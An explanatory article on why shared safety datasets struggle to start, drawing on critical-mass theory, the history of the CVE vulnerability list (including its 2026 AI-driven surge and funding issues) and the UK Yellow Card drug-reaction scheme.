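# The cold start problem in safety data and how it has been overcome

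## What is the cold start problem, and why are safety datasets especially prone to it?

The cold start problem is the difficulty of starting a shared dataset that needs contributions to be valuable, when people have little reason to contribute while it is empty. A shared safety dataset collects records from more than one person or organisation, which people use to learn how, and how often, a product, an activity or a natural hazard causes harm.

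Safety datasets come in several kinds. Lists of flaws catalogue a product's known defects so that users can check whether they are exposed. Reports of harm describe incidents, which are events in which a system caused harm. Some schemes also count near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Many of these reports are spontaneous, meaning they come from someone who happened to notice a suspected problem rather than from a planned study. Routine measurements are readings that observers take on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as air pressure at a weather station. Usage logs store people's requests to an AI model, its answers and, for agents, the actions it took. Test results give systems' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

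AI developers, researchers and governments are now trying to build several safety datasets at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three public collections of AI incidents and finds that legal duties to report vary widely between jurisdictions. Where no duty applies, these datasets depend on people choosing to report. Economists and sociologists developed most of the theory of such choices in the 1970s and 1980s, using examples such as telephones and riots.

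### The critical-mass model

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, was studying how a company might launch a video telephone service. Nobody gains from subscribing until there is someone to call. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, reprints Rohlfs's paper with a guide to its algebra. In the simplest version, a person who would pay *w* for a network that everyone had joined will pay only *fw* when a fraction *f* of the population has joined. Rohlfs assumed that *w* is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the keenest people subscribe first, the least keen subscriber has *w* = 100(1 − *f*) and will pay 100*f*(1 − *f*). The market is in equilibrium when this amount equals the price.

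At a price of 16 there are three such points, at zero, 20% and 80% of the population. Zero is one of them because nobody wants to be the only subscriber. If 15% have joined, the least interested of them find the service worth less than 16 and leave, which makes it worth less to the rest, until nobody is left. If 25% have joined, more people find it worth joining, and the service grows to 80%. The 20% point is the critical mass, meaning the amount of data or number of contributors beyond which a dataset (here, a telephone service) attracts more without special effort.

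Rohlfs pointed out that a service can be viable, meaning that some set of users would sustain it, and still never start. This distinction matters for data too. One remedy Rohlfs considered was to give the service free to a chosen group for a while. But Rohlfs warned that half measures are "worse than useless", because if the group is too small, the service collapses when the free period ends and the money is gone.

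The same reasoning fits a closed exchange, a dataset or channel that only contributing members may use. Let *n* be the number of other members and *a* the value to a newcomer of what each of them contributes. Let *s* be the private benefit, which is what a contributor gains from contributing that a mere reader of the data does not get: a fee, say, or public credit. Let *c* be the cost of contributing, including staff time and legal risk. An organisation joins if

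*s* + *a*·*n* ≥ *c*

which is to say, once *n* reaches (*c* − *s*)/*a*.

If *c* = 10, *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0 in an industry of 50 firms, no firm joins an exchange with fewer than 20 members. A firm that joins an empty exchange pays 10 and gets nothing, so the exchange stays empty. In a full exchange, each firm pays 10 and receives 0.5 × 49 = 24.5, so none leaves. Both states are stable, and the industry can stay in the empty one for years although every firm would be better off by 14.5 in the full one. At exactly 20 members, the outcome depends on whether outsiders join before members leave. An outsider would join because it sees 20 members, while each member would leave because it sees only 19 others, worth 9.5. Rohlfs noticed that the outcome can depend in the same way on how quickly people join and drop out.

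Organisers can change the numbers in several ways.

| Change | Members needed before the next firm joins |
|---|---|
| None (*c* = 10, *a* = 0.5, *s* = 0) | 20 |
| Private benefit rises to 4 | 12 |
| Cost falls to 6 | 12 |
| Private benefit rises to 4 and cost falls to 6 | 4 |
| Seed data worth as much as 15 members' contributions | 5 |
| Private benefit rises to 10 | 0 |

Adding one unit of private benefit lowers the threshold by two members, as does cutting the cost by one unit. Seed data, the records that organisers add before asking others to contribute, have the same effect as members who never leave, but only if a firm cannot get those records elsewhere. If organisers fill an exchange with newspaper reports, a firm has no reason to join, since it can read the newspapers itself.

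Real firms differ in their costs and interests, and these differences can decide the outcome. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person's benefits exceed the costs. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, the first person riots unprompted, the second joins after seeing one rioter, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots, even though the crowd is almost identical. In the exchange, a firm's threshold is its own value of (*c* − *s*)/*a*, and the absence of one firm with a low threshold can keep all those with higher thresholds from sharing. A survey showing that most firms favour sharing therefore predicts little about whether they will share. In a later study of these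 models, Macy and Evtushenko wrote that Granovetter moved attention from the average level of interest to its distribution.

*A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) uses "critical mass" to mean the few unusually interested or well-resourced participants who make large contributions while most do little. What they can achieve depends on how contributions turn into results. If the first contributions produce most of the benefit, a few people can provide all that is needed and everyone else can benefit without contributing. If early contributions achieve almost nothing and later ones a great deal, the few have to make the early contributions themselves until others find it worth joining. The paper gives the example of a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes facing a school closure that would cost each owner $20,000. A lawyer who can prevent it charges $100,000. No ordinary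 owner would pay that alone, but a developer with 50 unsold houses stands to lose $1 million and would gladly pay the entire bill.

Large groups are more likely to contain such a developer. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, showed that this can outweigh the usual temptation to free ride when the cost of a good hardly rises with the number of people who share it. A database meets that condition, since adding another reader costs almost nothing. But the argument applies only in part, because a rich sponsor can pay for computers, staff and any records that can be compiled from public sources, but can't hire someone else to supply what only a particular pilot, doctor or company knows.

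### Open datasets

Anyone can read an open dataset, whether or not they contribute. A contributor gets *s* + *a*·*n* − *c*, and someone who only reads gets *a*·*n*. Both get the value of everyone else's data, so contributing is worthwhile only if the private benefit *s* is at least the cost *c*. With a cost of 10 and a private benefit of 4, a closed exchange grows by itself once it has 12 members, but an open dataset gets no contributions at any size.

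*Discretionary databases as social dilemmas*, an early study of office databases by Connolly, Thorn and Heminger, analysed cases in which several people each hold information useful to the others, but sharing it takes effort. Contributors gain no new information by submitting a record because they already know what it contains.

Thorn and Connolly also tested the idea in an experiment, summarised in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (Oliver and Marwell, 2001). Each player managed a country's farm output and knew that country's demand for crops. Players could pay to add this information to a database that everyone could read. They contributed less when contributing cost more, and less when some players had more useful information or more to gain than others. They contributed more when they could bid for one another's information. Group size made no difference. Each record had a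 fixed value, so the experiment is a fair test of the cancelling sum above but a poorer guide to datasets whose records are worth more together.

Paying contributors has two drawbacks. First, somebody must fund the payments, and since everyone benefits from them, each party would rather leave that cost to the others too. Second, as Kalman, Fulk and Monge (2000) point out in *A Motivational Model for Resolving Social Dilemmas in Discretionary Databases*, managers can rarely specify in advance what a good contribution would contain, especially when its purpose is to challenge how people work. A scheme that pays per report may therefore collect many reports that nobody needs.

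Their alternative relies on loyalty. They model a person's motivation as the product of four terms: identification with the group, the belief that a successful database would help the group, the belief that colleagues can together make the database succeed, and the belief that one's own contribution makes a difference. If any term is zero, the person has no motivation to contribute. An empty database especially weakens the belief that colleagues can make it succeed, even among public-spirited people.

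An open dataset can still have a critical mass, but only if the private benefit of contributing rises, or the cost falls, as more people contribute. Suppose credit for contributing is worth more in a well-known dataset, so that *s* starts at 4 and rises by 0.05 with each existing contributor. At 120 contributors, *s* reaches the cost of 10, and the dataset then grows unaided. Closing the dataset would achieve this sooner, but it would shut out readers who could have used the records to prevent harm.

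### Adopting a dataset and supplying it

An organization can adopt a dataset's names or format without sending records to it. For example, a security company might label flaws with the identifiers from a common list but never report one itself.

Adoption behaves like Rohlfs's telephone network even when the dataset is open. Two tools that use the same names can exchange results, and a company that reads the list but keeps its own private names does not get that benefit. So *a*·*n* does not cancel, and adoption can tip all at once, as it eventually did with CVE, the common list of software flaws, after a period of confused naming. M. Lynne Markus, who studied communication systems such as electronic mail, argued that they are stable only when everyone uses them or no one does. Kalman and colleagues report that Markus recommended subsidising early adopters' equipment and training, in effect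 borrowing against the system's later value.

In drug safety, for example, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, advises companies to use standard terms, such as those in the medical dictionary MedDRA, so that differences in wording do not hide or distort a pattern of side effects across trials. Using standard terms also makes a company's records easier to combine with others', but the company must still decide whether to share them.

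The two decisions also differ in how long they commit people. Schmalensee observes that expectations about what others will choose matter a lot when a technology is hard to abandon, and very little when users can leave at will. A naming scheme is hard to abandon once an organisation has rebuilt its software around it, so a credible early backer can do much to determine which scheme wins. Contributors, however, decide again with each new record whether to supply it, and they can stop at any time. The number of organisations that "use" a dataset is therefore poor evidence that records will keep arriving.

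### Why safety data are harder to gather

Serious harms are usually rare, which makes a small dataset nearly worthless for finding them. Let *p* be the probability that one use of a product causes a given harm, and *r* the reporting rate, the share of those harms that somebody reports. Under-reporting, the share of real events that never reach the dataset, is then 1 − *r*. A single use produces a report with probability *p*·*r*. If uses are independent, the probability that *N* of them produce no report is

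(1 − *p*·*r*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*p*·*r*·*N*)

For a 95% chance of at least one report, this must fall to 0.05. That requires *p*·*r*·*N* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so

*N* ≈ 3/(*p*·*r*)

For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses, with 10% of cases reported, *N* is 3/(0.0001 × 0.1), or about 300,000 uses. If every case were reported, *N* would be 30,000.

Doctors call the version without the reporting rate the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event. After *n* operations without one, for *n* above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n* at the 95% confidence limit. Researchers also use the rule to plan studies. The protocol *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* uses an adverse reaction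 rate of 0.079% to calculate that about 3,800 participants would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Its designers chose 20,000 because they also wanted to estimate the rate and look for its causes.

A drug company can also learn little about rare harms before a drug goes on sale. For long-term treatments of conditions that are not life-threatening, FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people take the drug in trials. By the same rule, if none of them suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 500. FDA acknowledges in its guidance that some risks will appear only after tens of thousands or even millions of patients have used the drug, and by then the evidence is scattered among their doctors.

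Even 300,000 uses may be too few. One report is informative when the harm almost never happens by itself, as with FDA's examples of severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia (bone marrow failure). A sudden death in a patient with heart disease could easily have had another cause, so the guidance calls for a comparison group in such cases. The example needs about 630,000 uses for a 95% chance of at least three reports. *r* is also usually unknown, so a count of spontaneous reports cannot by itself show how common a side effect is.

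The rarity of these reports is a strong reason to pool them. If ten companies each see 30,000 of the 300,000 uses, each has only a 26% chance of receiving a report, against 95% for the ten together. The same rarity makes it hard to start. The simple model gives every contributor's data the same value *a*, but the first company to share a rare-harm record adds it to a dataset that is still too small to show a pattern. This is the slow-starting case in Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira's theory, where somebody has to keep contributing for a long time before there are results to show.

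Those costs are unusually high because a safety record is often an admission. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. A company in that position may also avoid writing records at all, which leaves it with nothing to share if it later changes its mind. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report will not be used against whoever made it, or will be used only in limited ways. It lowers *c* directly, but how much depends on whether the people reporting believe the promise.

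Companies also worry that competitors will quote their incident reports to customers, or learn from their mistakes without suffering the consequences. The largest companies have the most to lose this way and the least to gain from sharing, since they already hold much of what others could tell them. In the earlier example, if a market leader values each other member's data at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the number of members it needs before joining rises from 20 to 100. The industry has only 50 firms, so the leader never joins, and smaller members don't get the records they most wanted. This is consistent with Thorn and Connolly's finding that unequal information reduces contributions.

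Suppose an open record costs its contributor 10 and is worth 0.5 to each of 100 other companies. Sharing it would create 50 units of value, but a company that considers only its own accounts will still not send it. Passengers, patients and bystanders may gain far more than the companies do, but such a contributor ignores their gain too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that adverse event reporting may work better for risks that the reporters themselves have a common interest in tracking, or where safe harbours or other incentives support it. For AI, it suggests combining mandatory reports from model developers with voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models. A legal duty penalises companies for not reporting, which can make reporting worthwhile even when *s* is zero and the dataset is empty.

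## How did rival security companies come to share one list of software flaws?

In September 1999, competing security companies helped launch Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software flaw a single name. Two employees of the non-profit company MITRE had proposed the list in public eight months earlier. No law required the companies to help, and some held copyright in their own catalogues of flaws.

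### Twelve names for one flaw

The phf program was a phonebook that ran on web servers, and a flaw in it let attackers run commands on the server remotely. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that a dozen organisations used for this flaw in 1998. The security company AXENT called it "phf CGI allows remote command execution". CERT, a centre that issues security warnings, called it "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code", and on the mailing list Bugtraq it was "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". The names used by Cisco and its rival ISS differed only in capitalisation.

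The names caused trouble for anyone who used more than one security product. A company might run a scanner, which searches computers for known flaws, and an intrusion detection system, which watches the network for attacks. When the detection system raised an alarm, staff had to work out whether the scanner had found the targeted flaw on the machine under attack, and which of the software supplier's notices contained the fix. At each step they had to read descriptions and guess which ones matched.

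MITRE, which gives technical support to the US government, had this problem when its internal security committee wanted to combine several companies' tools in one database. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) reports what MITRE found when it looked up flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One scanner made 13 checks for such flaws, and its documentation cited 6 CERT advisories. One database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Nobody could tell from these numbers how many NFS flaws existed or which source was the most complete.

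One way to connect such sources is to draw up a mapping for every pair of databases, meaning a table that shows which entries in one correspond to which in the other. With *n* databases, this takes

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

mappings, so 12 databases need 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66. If the owner of each database maps it to a common list instead, 12 mappings are enough. A thirteenth database adds 12 mappings under the first method and only one under the second.

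A computer can then deduce the other matches. In Mann and Christey's sample list, the name CE3 stands for one of the NFS flaws. Check 7002 in one scanner and entry 798 in ISS's database both correspond to CE3, so they concern the same flaw. This method loses some precision, because two entries that each overlap only partly with CE3 may have nothing to do with each other. Mann and Christey thought the loss acceptable because, in their experience, nobody was maintaining the pairwise mappings.

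### A design that left little to argue about

Mann and Christey presented their proposal in January 1999 at a workshop at Purdue University. Other researchers were trying, without success, to agree on how to classify flaws. Mann and Christey proposed a plain list with no classification. They pointed out that Lavoisier and his colleagues had listed the 33 known chemical elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged them in his periodic table. Chemists needed common names before they could work out a good classification, and security specialists could likewise name flaws while they still disagreed about how to sort them.

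An entry would contain only a unique name and a description that distinguished the flaw from others. Every extra field would have given the companies more to disagree about. MITRE had already struggled to record which operating systems each flaw affected. It gave up on precise records for the time being because listing every version and patch would have taken an overwhelming amount of testing.

The list also needed a consistent level of detail. "Buffer overflow", a common type of programming error, was too general to be an entry, but a separate entry for every individual fault would have been too specific. Mann and Christey noticed that most security tools already used a level in between, at which phf counted as one flaw, and proposed that the list use it too. Companies could then match their records to the list without reorganising them.

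Anyone would be free to copy the list, unlike some of the most complete existing databases, such as ISS's X-Force, whose owners restricted copying. The list would serve only as a "logical bridge" between databases. A company could keep selling its own descriptions, risk ratings and repair advice, and would add the common name alongside its own. Mann and Christey wrote that the list had to be "politically" sharable, and that a single neutral authority might have to settle disputes between competing interests.

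MITRE became that authority and kept the list narrow, although by 2002 some users were asking for risk levels, affected products and fixes. Martin and colleagues explain that adding these would have increased the workload and brought CVE closer to competing with companies that sold databases of flaws. In *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999) call the restricted scope one of the main reasons the project kept making progress. They also admit that it made the list much less useful by itself, since an entry did not tell a system administrator how to fix the flaw.

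### The launch

MITRE started the list from existing sources rather than asking companies to contribute to an empty one. By 28 April 1999 it had compiled a draft of 663 flaws from a vulnerability database, six network scanners, an intrusion detection system's attack signatures, a hacker site's collection of attack programs, CERT's advisories and posts from security mailing lists. ISS, two other security companies and the training organisation SANS supplied further information.

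Companies could find most of this seed data elsewhere, but only MITRE showed which records in different sources described the same flaw. The draft made security products much easier to compare. One security tool covered 197 of the flaws, or 30%, and another covered 270, or 41%. CERT's advisories covered 14% and the hacker site 7%. The draft left out some known flaws, so these percentages overstate how much each source covered. Even so, they showed each company that its rivals knew of flaws it had missed.

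MITRE then set up an Editorial Board to check the draft. The board first met on 9 May 1999 at a SANS conference in Baltimore. Martin and colleagues write that it began with 12 commercial and research organisations, while the CVE Program's *History* describes an initial board of 19 members, which probably counts people at a slightly later date. The board had been adding members since it began, and Baker and colleagues name 23 in September 1999, of whom 4 worked for MITRE. The other 19 came from 17 organisations and included employees of the competing companies ISS, AXENT, BindView and Cisco, as well as academics and the people behind two security mailing lists.

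Board members discussed proposed entries by email, in groups of similar flaws. They could vote to accept an entry, ask for changes or reject it. A moderator from MITRE then announced a provisional decision and allowed a few days for objections before making it final. The board left disputed entries for later, so the public list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, compared with 663 in the draft. If MITRE had waited for agreement on the whole draft, it would have had to settle what counts as a vulnerability, which the board was still debating.

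Board members also staffed a CVE booth at a SANS conference as part of the launch. System administrators who had struggled with mismatched names could hear about the list there from companies that normally competed for their business. Martin and colleagues thought this sent a very powerful message, though they did not measure its effect. Buyers would understandably want the main companies to back a naming scheme that would be hard to abandon.

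### Filling the list

In November 1999 MITRE asked each board member for a "top 100" of flaws that the list should include. Eight organisations sent over 800 submissions in total. MITRE then asked for much more. According to the CVE Program's *2000 News* (2000), four organisations had handed over material from their databases by 18 May 2000, and six more had by 2 June. These ten organisations contributed about 8,400 submissions. Martin and colleagues describe what happened to them in their 2002 report.

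| Outcome | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed as duplicates or as outside CVE's definition | 2,500 | 30% |
| Waiting for more information from the contributor | 3,900 | 46% |
| Set aside for further study | 1,100 | 13% |
| Used to create new candidates | 900 | 11% |

A candidate was a proposed entry that the board had not yet accepted. The last 900 submissions produced 563 candidates, because several companies had often described the same flaw. Overall, MITRE received about 15 records for each candidate it created. It proposed these candidates to the board in September 2001, more than a year after the databases arrived.

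The largest group of records failed because they were vague or had no references. Their owners had written them for their own products, and outsiders could not always tell which flaw a record described. Many of the 1,100 records that MITRE set aside described insecure settings, such as default passwords, rather than programming errors. There could be thousands of these settings, and nobody had agreed on how to count them.

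Each submission also took work. A program looked for records that shared unusual words with it, such as a product's name, and showed an analyst the closest matches, usually ten. The analyst decided which of them described the same flaw, looked for confirmation from the software's maker and wrote a description. An editor then reviewed it. Martin and colleagues call the analyst's part a bottleneck. A backlog of new flaws built up in the summer of 2001 while MITRE's staff were busy with old ones.

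### What contributors got back

After MITRE processed a company's submissions, it sent the company two files. The "backmap" showed which CVE name belonged to each of the company's records. The "gapmap" listed new candidates that the company had not submitted and so might not know about.

Anyone could read the list, but only companies that had sent in their databases received these files, which saved them much of the mapping work and showed where their products might have gaps. Contributing also took little effort, since the databases already existed and MITRE did the conversion.

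A company with a finished mapping could also advertise its product as "CVE-compatible", meaning that customers could search it for flaws by CVE name. From October 1999, MITRE published companies' declarations of compatibility on its website, with a quotation endorsing CVE if the company wished. The declarations covered 15 products that month, about 30 six months later, 43 from 29 organisations by December 2000, and 81 by May 2002. Magazines that reviewed security tools began to treat support for CVE names as a desirable feature.

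These figures overstate how many products worked with CVE names. A company could make a declaration while it was still working towards compatibility, and MITRE did not test the product. MITRE only began trying out a formal evaluation, with a logo for products that passed, in February 2002. But the declarations show that companies thought the CVE name would help them sell their products.

Government buyers later strengthened this incentive. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended that federal agencies use CVE-compatible products whenever possible. In 2004 the US Defense Information Systems Agency required that products for some of its security work use CVE names. Vendors had already signed up dozens of products by then, so these measures cannot explain how adoption began.

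### From collecting flaws to delegating the work

For the first few years, companies adopted CVE names much faster than they supplied new entries. In 2002 MITRE was still receiving 150 to 500 submissions a month from four organisations that tracked newly announced flaws, which its staff had to sort through. Researchers and software makers reserved CVE numbers ahead of an announcement in only 10 to 20 cases a month.

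Reserving numbers made the list much easier to maintain, because MITRE no longer had to work out afterwards whether several announcements concerned the same flaw. A researcher who had found a flaw could ask MITRE for a number and include it in the first public warning, so that everyone used the same number from the start. BindView and a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published warnings with reserved numbers in the spring of 2000, and CERT and IBM did so later that year.

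MITRE also gave blocks of numbers to large software makers and to neutral bodies that passed reports between researchers and software makers. These organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, could number a flaw without telling MITRE what it was, which reduced the risk of a leak before a fix was ready. To prevent abuse, MITRE let software makers number only flaws in their own products and required them to count flaws by CVE's rules, even when their own rules would have given a different total. Neutral bodies were not allowed to use early access to numbers to gain an advantage over competitors.

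Delegation made sense because the maker of a program usually knows more about its flaws than anyone at MITRE and has to write a warning to its customers anyway. Adding a CVE number takes little effort and lets the customers' scanners recognise the flaw. This benefit grows as more scanners use CVE names, which is how an open dataset can reach critical mass. By 2018, the CVE Program reported that numbering authorities had assigned every new entry.

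| Date | Size of the list |
|---|---|
| September 1999 | 321 entries |
| June 2000 | 700 entries |
| October 2000 | 1,077 entries |
| May 2002 | 2,032 entries and 2,325 candidates |
| December 2018 | More than 100,000 entries |

### A single funder

Hundreds of thousands of records now carry CVE names, but one government contract pays for the programme. MITRE runs its central office, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, sponsors it. The contract nearly ended in April 2025, and CPO Magazine (2025) reported that MITRE used a clause in it to secure 11 more months of funding. Without the money, existing records would have remained available on GitHub, but nobody would have added new ones.

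CVE had passed critical mass long before, and its contributors did not want to leave, but it was still vulnerable because they depended on a central office that none of them paid for. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) reports that members of the CVE Board responded by announcing a new non-profit organisation that could take over the list.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* reports that the US government has always been the programme's only funder and that the annual budget is not public. It recommends a successor called the Global Vulnerability Catalog, funded by several governments, charities and industry. The catalogue would issue names and keep the basic records, and countries or regions would build their own services on top of it.

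The European Union's vulnerability database gives Europeans another place to look up flaws, but it relies on CVE for their names. If CVE stopped issuing names, the database would need another source of common names. The confusion of 1998 could return if several organisations stepped in with different ones.

CISA opposes handing the programme to a private body, arguing that private organisations have conflicts of interest. The 11-month extension was due to end in March 2026, and CISA was still sponsoring the programme that September, when it published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) quotes an agency official promising to sustain CVE "into the foreseeable future".

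Some in Congress want to guarantee CISA's role more firmly by writing it into law through the annual defence bill, as *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June. In August, officials warned that detailed rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law would make it harder for CISA to withdraw, but it would not by itself bring in a second funder.

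### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, supplies much of what CVE's founders left out. It copies every CVE record, and NIST's analysts add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment. Many security teams use these details to decide which flaws to fix first.

In early 2024 the analysts began to fall behind. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones appeared. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said "Our ability to keep up is just not there" in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March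 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). He put the backlog at more than 30,000 records.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. *NIST Just Changed How It Tracks and Prioritizes CVEs* (Jha, 2026) lists three groups that now come first: flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in other software the government classes as critical. NIST moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that a numbering authority had already scored.

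A record without enrichment still has a name and a description, which was all that CVE promised in 1999. But users had come to rely on the enrichment, and NIST did not have contributors to share that work as the numbering authorities shared MITRE's. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database to cope with AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

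### AI-found flaws

AI tools have made it much cheaper to search software for flaws, and the list has grown faster in 2026 than forecasters expected. FIRST, an association of security response teams, had forecast 66,000 new CVE records for the year. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) notes that the total passed that number in September. O'Flaherty's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) mentions a later forecast of 96,000, which held only until November.

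Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, and that the website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. Both figures are about twice the 48,150 that CVE.ICU counted for all of 2025, and close to what the list accumulated in its first 19 years. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The increase comes from many researchers and companies, and VulnCheck credits only 442 of the records to Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude.

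More records do not necessarily make users better informed. VulnCheck finds that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be about 1,400 of the first 100,000 in 2026. Security teams have to find these in a list that has doubled in a year, while NIST analyses a smaller share of it.

Some of the new records are also false. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the invented flaws reached the National Vulnerability Database and that one received the maximum severity score of 10. In CVE's early years, a false report would have had to get past the Editorial Board. Members were supposed to accept a flaw only if the software's maker had acknowledged it, they had reproduced it themselves, or they had other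 confirmation they trusted. The board took about four months to approve the first 321 entries, whereas the list has grown by more than 300 records a day in 2026.

MITRE's own records also contain errors. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that an old system caused the wrong times and that MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. CISA's improvement plan covers governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of the plan's proposed measures of success could already be calculated, but that the programme does not publish them. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, objected that the plan ignores the growing share of new records with no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, a company's tools cannot reliably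 match the record to the software the company runs, so someone has to read the description and decide.

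## How did drug regulators get doctors to report suspected side effects?

In May 1964 the UK's new drug safety committee asked every doctor in the country to report suspected side effects, and by the end of 1965 it had received about 4,500 reports. Unlike the security companies that filled the CVE list, doctors had no existing database to contribute and no product that reporting would help them sell. They had to write each report during a busy working day and got almost nothing for it.

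### The letter of May 1964

The committee was set up because of thalidomide, a sedative whose manufacturer promoted it for morning sickness. TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), from a review led by the former deputy chief medical officer Jeremy Metters, describes what happened. The drug went on sale in the UK in April 1958. The first reports of babies with malformed limbs came from Germany in 1959, but the manufacturer rejected any link, and the drug stayed on sale in both countries until late 1961. It harmed an estimated 10,000 babies worldwide, more than 500 of them in the UK. No British office collected such cases, so a doctor who had seen one had no easy way to learn of the others.

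The government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in June 1963 under Sir Derrick Dunlop. On 4 May 1964 Dunlop wrote to all doctors to announce a register of adverse reactions, and he sent dentists a similar letter in June. He asked them to promptly report "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment" on a reply-paid yellow card. The register soon became known as the Yellow Card scheme.

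Dunlop wanted doctors to report their suspicions without needing proof. One doctor with one patient can rarely prove that a drug caused an illness, and a doctor who waits for proof may never report at all. Because the reports are only suspicions, some blame the wrong drug, and the committee's staff have to compare cases to find out which ones do.

The letter also assured doctors that the committee would treat every report as confidential, and that health ministers had promised never to use the information for disciplinary purposes or for enquiries about prescribing costs. Doctors had reason to care about both uses, because a report often names a drug that the doctor prescribed, and the National Health Service paid for most prescriptions. Forty years later, Metters's committee found nobody who wanted to change these terms.

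### Ten years without growth

Hansard (1980), the official record of UK parliamentary debates, lists all the early yearly totals that the government gave Parliament. The table adds some later years from other sources.

| Year | Yellow Card reports |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 9 |
| 1964 | 1,073 |
| 1965 | 3,425 |
| 1966 | 1,936 |
| 1969 | 3,411 |
| 1975 | 3,275 |
| 1976 | 4,929 |
| 1977 | 8,424 |
| 1979 | 7,662 |
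| 1986 | 15,527 |
| 2000 | 33,151 |
| 2003 | 18,080 |

William Inman, the doctor who ran the register in its early years, later remembered about a thousand cards a month, but according to the official figures, the committee received an average of 285 a month even in 1965, the busiest year of the decade. TSO's figure of up to 100 cards a week in the first year fits the official totals better if it describes the busiest weeks.

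Reports fell by 43% in 1966, and doctors sent fewer in 1975 than they had ten years earlier. The register had received over 29,000 yellow cards by the end of 1974, more than 28,000 of them after 1964, but its growth did not lead doctors to send more. The theory of open datasets would predict this, since doctors who never sent a card also benefited from the warnings.

The yearly number of reports then rose by half in 1976 and by another 71% in 1977. TSO links the rise to three events of the mid-1970s: the heart drug practolol left the market after it was found to damage patients' eyes and skin, the regulator started a drug safety bulletin called *Current Problems*, and it put a yellow page in family doctors' prescription pads to remind them to report. In January 1976, the regulator also began marking new drugs with a black triangle to show that it wanted them monitored especially closely.

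Nobody ran these changes as an experiment, so their effects are hard to separate. The regulator had already sent doctors a warning about practolol in January 1975, but it received no more reports that year than the year before. The scandal may have made doctors more willing to report, but the timing suggests they also needed reminding. Reports stayed high through 1979, long after the news coverage of practolol had ended.

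The next big rise came when the regulator made reporting easier by putting the cards into prescription pads and the British National Formulary, the drug handbook that most doctors keep within reach. Bem, Breckenridge and colleagues (1988), in *Review of yellow cards (1986)*, attribute much of the record total of 15,527 reports to these cards. They found that the kinds of serious reactions reported were broadly the same as in previous years, which suggests that the extra reports were not mainly about trivial complaints.

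Later totals have to be read with care. Hansard (2004) gives 33,151 reports for 2000, nearly twice the previous year's total, and TSO links the jump to a campaign to vaccinate all British children against meningitis C. Millions of doses produced many reports that year, and the total fell afterwards.

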